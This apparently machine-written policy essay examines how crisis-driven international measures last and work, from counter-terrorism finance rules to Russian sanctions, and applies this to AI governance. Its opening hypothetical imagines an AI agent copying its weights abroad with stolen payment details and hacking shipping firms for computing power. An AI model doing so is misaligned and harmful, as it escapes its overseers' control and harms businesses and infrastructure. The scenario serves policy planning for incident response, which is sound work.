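Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent. Its engineers find that the agent has copied its weights to servers it had rented in Ireland, Singapore and China with stolen payment details. Some of the copies are breaking into shipping companies to get more computing power, and cargo bookings start to fail in Rotterdam and Shanghai.

| Day | Without preparation | With preparation |
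|---|---|---|
| Monday | The engineers suspect human hackers. Lawyers advise the company to say nothing yet. | The company cannot confirm that it can shut the agent down, which is an agreed trigger. It calls a US duty officer, who warns Beijing, Brussels and Singapore that evening. |
| Tuesday | More bookings fail in Shanghai. Chinese officials suspect an American attack. | China's duty officer authenticates the warning and asks which servers to look for. Cloud providers in Ireland and Singapore close the agent's accounts. |
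| Wednesday | Cloud providers see odd traffic but do not know that it has a single cause. | The agent has opened new accounts. Engineers send out a better description of its copies. |
| Thursday | A journalist publishes leaked messages. US officials look for the right person to call in Beijing. | The story leaks. Governments publish the advice they drafted on Monday. |
| Friday | The company admits what happened. China blocks several American cloud services. | Chinese providers shut the last known servers. Beijing asks for proof that it was an accident and receives only some of the records. |
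| Weekend | Western leaders condemn the incident and agree to meet. | A dozen governments begin talks on a six-page draft about reporting AI incidents. |

In the prepared version, Washington and Beijing make first contact about three days earlier. Those days matter a lot because the agent is making more copies of itself and Chinese officials are deciding whether their country is under attack. But even with preparation, nobody can be sure by Sunday that every copy is gone, and no government has agreed to limit how companies test agents.

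In December 2026, cloud providers could already close accounts within minutes. The duty officers, the agreed trigger and the six-page draft would be new, or at least not publicly known.

The hardest step is Monday evening's message to Beijing. The duty officer would have to tell a rival that an American company had lost control of a powerful model whose weights were on servers in China. Chinese engineers could delete the copies or keep one to study. A president might well order the officer to wait, unless the two governments had already agreed what each would do with the other's model.

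## Do measures adopted in haste last, and do they work?

Measures that governments adopt in a hurry can last for decades, but how long a measure lasts doesn't show how well it works. COVAX, for example, closed in 2023 after delivering nearly 2 billion vaccine doses. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, makes the same distinction for international organisations, where a busy organisation may achieve little of substance and one that winds down may have finished its job.

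The financial rules of 2001, the freeze on Russia's reserves and the main bank reforms after the 2008 crisis were all still in place in late 2026, but their results have been mixed.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 and the FATF standards | In force after 25 years | Most countries have the laws, but researchers dispute the effect on crime |
| EU freeze on Russia's central bank assets | In force, with no end date | Russia lost the use of the money but fought on for years |
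| Financial Stability Board | Still operating | Regulators coordinate through it, but it cannot bind them |
| Basel III | Partly in force, after delays | Large banks hold more capital than in 2008, but the rules differ between countries |

### The rules of 2001 no longer need a majority

Resolution 1373 has no end date, so the Security Council has never had to renew it. The Council might not manage to adopt the same resolution today. On 11 September 2026, it held a briefing on terrorism to mark 25 years since the attacks. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on the subject in five years. Such a statement is weaker than a resolution, but talks over which groups to mention and how to describe new technology were still reportedly tense.

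The Council also fixed a weakness of the early years, when a few experts on short contracts had to process reports from nearly every country. In 2004 it created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, an office of about 40 people. Its experts visit countries, with their governments' consent, to see whether the laws work in practice. States' legal duties are permanent, but the Council has to extend the mandate of the directorate that monitors them every few years.

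The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) added a ninth recommendation on terrorist financing, covering cash couriers, in 2004 and merged all nine into its main standards in 2012. The organisation operated under fixed-term mandates for 30 years, until ministers gave it an open-ended one in 2019. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007, so both came under rules they had no part in writing. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but Russia still has to apply the standards.

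### The EU changed who has to find the votes

The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022 under sanctions that all 27 member states had to renew every six months, according to SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies. They always did, but at each deadline any government could demand something in return for its consent. In January 2025, Hungary delayed a renewal until it received assurances about its energy supplies. Two months later, the other members agreed to take several people off the sanctions list to win Hungary's consent to another extension.

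On 12 December 2025 the EU moved the frozen assets out of this process. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the assets or reserves of Russia's central bank. It is based on Article 122 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which covers economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority, normally at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Dawn's *EU agrees to freeze Russian assets* (2025) puts the assets at €210 billion.

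The regulation describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. The ban is to end when three conditions are met:

- Russia stops its war against Ukraine.
- Russia pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

The European Commission has to review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after that, but the ban continues unless the Council amends the regulation. Ending the freeze now requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, whereas before December 2025 keeping it required the votes of all 27 member states.

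SIEPS warns that countries that strongly opposed this change may block other EU decisions that require unanimity, and that Article 122 allows little democratic control. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still foreign policy, so the EU had no power to adopt it under Article 122, which covers economic policy. The frozen assets serve as security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, and *From Security to Economics* warns that the weak legal basis could make that security harder to enforce.

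The other economic sanctions still expire unless every member agrees to extend them. In June 2026 EU leaders agreed for the first time to extend them by 12 months instead of six (Kurier, *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmalig um zwölf Monate*, 2026). They now run to 31 July 2027 (BlackSeaNews, *Офіційно* [Officially]). The EU first imposed them in 2014, so they have lasted 12 years despite repeatedly coming within months of expiry.

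### The 2008 reforms lasted unevenly

The Financial Stability Board has survived without a treaty. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and its small secretariat works from another organisation's offices in Basel. Governments keep it because it is cheap and their finance ministries and central banks find it useful.

Basel III, which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses, has done less well. Regulators agreed on its first part in 2010 and its last part in December 2017, nine years after Lehman Brothers failed. The last part was due to take effect in January 2022, but regulators postponed it by a year during the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but put off the rules on trading risks to January 2027, and Britain postponed its version to the same month. Both worried their banks would be at a disadvantage if the United States did not follow.

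In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16%. The banks campaigned against it, even running television advertisements. In September 2024 a senior Federal Reserve official outlined a version that would have roughly halved the increase. Regulators adopted neither version, and their successors under President Trump started again.

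The United States had already relaxed some of its own reforms. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had automatically faced stricter supervision, but in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers but also found that weaker rules and supervision after 2018 had contributed.

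### What keeps a measure in force

Resolution 1373 and the EU's new freeze both continue unless members vote to end them. This helps a measure stay in force, but it doesn't explain why governments and companies keep applying it.

Some measures last partly because they have staff. A secretariat puts an item on the next agenda, notices which countries have not reported, and drafts the next set of rules. Without staff to do this, a measure depends on ministers remembering it.

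National law and company practice probably do the most to keep such measures in place. After 2001, parliaments made terrorist financing a crime, governments set up or expanded offices to analyse suspicious transactions, and banks bought software that checks customers' names against lists. Thousands of people now do this work. If the Security Council repealed resolution 1373, banks would still have to obey national laws and would probably go on checking names. Political scientists call this "lock-in". People invest in following a rule because they expect it to last, and their investment then makes the rule harder to abandon.

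Leaving or ignoring a measure can also be expensive. The FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their controls. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country on this list loses capital inflows worth 7.6% of its GDP on average. Pakistan spent four years on the list, until October 2022, and passed a series of laws to get off it. A country that delays Basel III faces no comparable penalty, and its banks may even gain an advantage over foreign rivals, at least until the next crisis.

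Chatham House adds that lasting reform needs people who build coalitions and sequence decisions so that they are hard to reverse. Opponents of reform can do the same. After 2008, the banks had more money and a more lasting interest in the details than the voters who had been angry with them.

### How international organisations die

Many international organisations die, although many political scientists have assumed that they almost never do. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died, at an average age of 23 years. Of those 218, 22% died within a decade of being founded.

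Only four organisations ended because their founding treaty expired. Governments replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58, merged 40 into other organisations and let 48 become inactive. The study counted an organisation as defunct after ten years without activity.

Organisations with worldwide membership survived much better than regional ones. European organisations were about seven times as likely to cease to exist at any given time as global ones, partly because of the two world wars. Organisations with many members and those with technical or scientific tasks were also more likely to last. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 did not survive the First World War and its aftermath. Those 16 included both security organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones.

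These patterns suggest that an AI body with a technical task, such as classifying incidents, would be more likely to survive a political crisis than one that looks like a military alliance. They do not prove that a large membership keeps an organisation alive, because successful organisations also attract members.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes bodies created by other international organisations, and cites earlier research which found that these ceased to exist at a higher rate in the 1980s and early 1990s. The omission matters because creating a body inside an existing organisation is one of the quickest ways to respond to a shock. The Counter-Terrorism Committee and the UN's scientific panel on AI were both created this way.

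Large organisations are less likely to collapse. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds only 21 cases since 1815 in which a major one ceased to exist. But the shocks that lead to new institutions can also end existing ones. *What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of their collapse.

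*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members leaves, but that they tend to survive the exit of a region's dominant power, which often returns after reforms. WHO may therefore outlast the American withdrawal, though with less money.

#### Organisations that survive without achieving much

An organisation can also stay open and achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members. Gray classed an active organisation as alive if its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard statistical model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar features. If they traded less, it was a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

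This is a rough test, because trade depends on much besides a secretariat's work. But the differences between organisations fit a plausible explanation. Organisations were more likely to be alive if they could attract good staff and their secretariats could act independently. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts after living conditions worsened in Georgetown, Guyana, where it has its headquarters. An international AI body would have to compete for engineers with AI companies, which can pay far more.

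An inactive organisation may still be worth keeping. Gray points out in a 2026 brief that a dormant body can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and contacts at low cost. In 1948 the United States set up an organisation of European governments to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. It lost its main purpose when the aid ended, but its members kept meeting and in 1961 turned it into the OECD. The OECD now runs one of the main AI incident monitors. A body that handles AI emergencies would ideally have little to do for years at a time, so how often it meets would be a poor measure of its value.

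### Most treaties have an end date

A treaty that expires has not necessarily failed. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty collection. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that most of them have a fixed term. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's book on the same sample, reports fixed terms in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

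Fixed terms are one of several ways to keep an agreement flexible. A withdrawal clause lets a state leave, and an escape clause lets it suspend a duty in difficult circumstances. The average agreement in the sample has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Some form of flexibility appears in 96% of the agreements.

Governments choose fixed terms more often when they are uncertain how an agreement will turn out, according to *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005). For example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected to grow more coffee and wanted room to expand. Both sides could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and the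 cooperation lasted for decades, while Brazil's share of exports fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

Fixed terms also seem to save time. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Part of the difference may be that governments give short terms to agreements that are easy to negotiate anyway. But the proposed explanation makes sense, because a government gains more by holding out for a better deal when the deal will bind it for longer.

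The danger is that an agreement will expire before its replacement takes effect. When the 1991 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in December 2009, the United States had no right to inspect Russian nuclear bases until a new treaty took effect more than a year later. That treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

### What haste got wrong

#### Freezing people's money without a hearing

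In October 2001 the UN's Taliban and al-Qaeda sanctions committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list. The EU froze his assets within days. Neither the UN nor the EU disclosed its evidence or gave Kadi a chance to reply. The committee worked under resolution 1267 of 1999, not resolution 1373, but the September 11 attacks had made governments far quicker to propose names and slower to question them.

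Kadi sued, and on 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The judges held that an EU law must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council decision, and that Kadi had a right to be heard and to have a court review his case. They did not claim a power to overrule the Security Council. The UN Charter therefore still obliged European governments to freeze the money, but their own court had forbidden them to do it in this way.

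The court left the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and kept his assets frozen. It lost again in 2010. The UN committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him, and in 2013 the court found that the EU had not substantiated any of the allegations.

The Security Council responded to such cases in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information, talks to the person concerned and reports to the committee. At first a single committee member could still keep a name on the list. Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them asks the full Council to decide. Most people who have completed the process have come off the list.

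This reform fixed only part of the problem, because the Ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. People on other UN lists have much weaker protection. Under resolution 1373, each state makes its own list, so a person's rights depend on local courts. EU courts have protected these rights effectively. In 2006 they annulled the EU's freeze on the funds of the Iranian opposition group People's Mojahedin, because the EU had given the group no reasons and no hearing.

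#### Charities and unwanted customers

The FATF's recommendation on charities, now Recommendation 8, originally called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to misuse by terrorists, but offered little evidence that this was true of charities in general. Some governments used the standard to justify controls on groups they disliked. In December 2020, for example, Turkey passed a law officially aimed at preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which also let the interior minister suspend charity leaders facing terrorism charges.

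In 2016, almost 15 years after adopting the recommendation, the FATF removed the claim about vulnerability and told governments to identify the charities at risk and concentrate on those. In 2023 it revised the text again to stress that measures must be proportionate. Many of the old restrictions remain because governments can rewrite a recommendation more quickly than they can repeal the laws based on it.

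Banks caused a related problem by closing the accounts of honest customers. A bank may be fined heavily for handling a terrorist's money, but it faces no penalty for refusing an honest customer. If the customer brings in little profit, the safest choice is to close the account. Many banks therefore dropped whole groups, such as charities working in war zones and companies that send migrants' earnings home. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of most such companies, including one that many Somali families relied on. In 2014 the FATF said that its standards did not call for dropping entire categories of customers, but the statement did not change the banks' incentives. In a 2017 survey, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks.

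The Security Council was also slow to protect aid workers. In December 2022 it exempted humanitarian aid from UN asset freezes. Some members worried that terrorists would exploit this, so the Council limited the exemption to two years for the al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions. In December 2024 it made the exemption permanent for those sanctions too. The time limit let hesitant governments try the measure before committing to it.

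#### Evasion of the Russian sanctions

Russia found it much easier to get around the trade controls than the asset freeze. One Belgian company, Euroclear, holds most of the assets frozen in Europe, and it obeys EU law. Microchips pass through many hands, and a trader in Turkey, Kyrgyzstan or Hong Kong could buy them legally and sell them on to Russia.

The coalition spent the following years closing gaps in its sanctions. In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to restrict sales to countries that helped Russia avoid the controls. In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and some banks in China and Turkey then became more cautious. By October 2025 the EU had adopted 19 packages of sanctions.

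Haste is not the only reason sanctions lose force, since targets also adapt to carefully designed ones over time. The allies spent nine months on the oil price cap, and Russia still evaded it by buying old tankers and insuring them outside the G7. According to the EU's December 2025 regulation, military spending had largely driven robust growth in Russia since 2022, but growth weakened markedly in 2025, partly because of high inflation and interest rates. The regulation attributes the worsening of Russia's public finances that year partly to tighter Western sanctions, lower oil prices and a stronger rouble.

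#### Do the financial rules reduce crime?

The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its rules in their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. It also acknowledged that many of them were not using these laws effectively.

The evidence on the measures' effect on crime is much weaker. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol put the share at about 0.1% and calculated that banks and other companies spend more than 100 times as much on compliance as authorities recover. Both percentages rest on rough guesses about the total amount of criminal money.

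Terrorist financing is even harder for banks to stop, because attacks are cheap. The September 11 attacks cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and the four men who bombed London in July 2005 spent less than £8,000. Islamic State raised most of its money from oil, taxes and extortion in territory it controlled, where bank rules had little effect.

Supporters of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. Payment records help investigators find a suspect's associates after an attack, and the rules may force terrorists to use slower and riskier methods. Both effects are plausible, but nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the rules. Governments everywhere adopted the rules at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group. Governments could have avoided part of this problem by deciding in 2001 what they would measure.

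### Rules for AI can age in months

AI rules are likely to become outdated much faster than rules on bank transfers, especially when they depend on a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a number that stands in for what the model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with one-eighth of the computing power, and so stay well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers or letting it reason for longer before it replies.

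Companies also design products to fit the rules. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and data-exchange speed. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China a version of its chip that exchanged data just slowly enough to comply. The US government took a year to close the gap.

#### Sunset clause or scheduled review?

A sunset clause suits this uncertainty in some ways. Governments could agree sooner if the commitment lasted only two years. A fixed term might also attract a reluctant power. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined the 1962 coffee agreement if it had been permanent, because the quotas went against its support for free trade. American officials who reject global governance of AI might similarly accept a temporary duty to report incidents.

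But a two-year rule adopted after a shock would expire once public attention had moved on. Companies could wait for it to expire instead of complying, and each renewal would give a reluctant government the kind of leverage Hungary had. An end date also doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will seriously reconsider a rule. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The last two lapsed in 2020, mostly because of a political dispute.

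A rule with a scheduled review stays in force while someone checks whether it still makes sense. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, but legislators can ignore the recommendation. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission change the computing threshold without a new law, though governments and the European Parliament can object.

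The Montreal Protocol is an international example of a review that can change binding rules. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, if necessary by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

An AI agreement could combine these methods by giving each part a different lifespan.

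| Part of the agreement | Suitable lifespan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn other countries about a loss of control | No end date, review every few years | It does not depend on a particular technology |
| Computing threshold or list of required tests | Review every six months, with power to change it | It may be out of date within a year |
| Emergency order to suspend a model | Weeks, unless renewed with reasons and a hearing | A mistake could do serious harm, as in Kadi's case |
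| Ban on a type of training | Fixed term, or until developers meet stated safety conditions | Governments may not yet know whether it is necessary |

The measure in the last row could follow the EU's freeze on Russian assets, which ends when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. Conditions keep pressure on the party that has to meet them, but it must be possible to verify that they have been met. If developers had to prove that a model could never escape human control, a temporary ban might become permanent in practice.

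Majority voting would not help in an agreement between only the United States and China, since neither could outvote the other. They could instead agree that the rules renew automatically every two years unless one of them gives six months' notice. Either could still leave, but the other would have time to negotiate, and the rules would not lapse just because officials were busy with something else.
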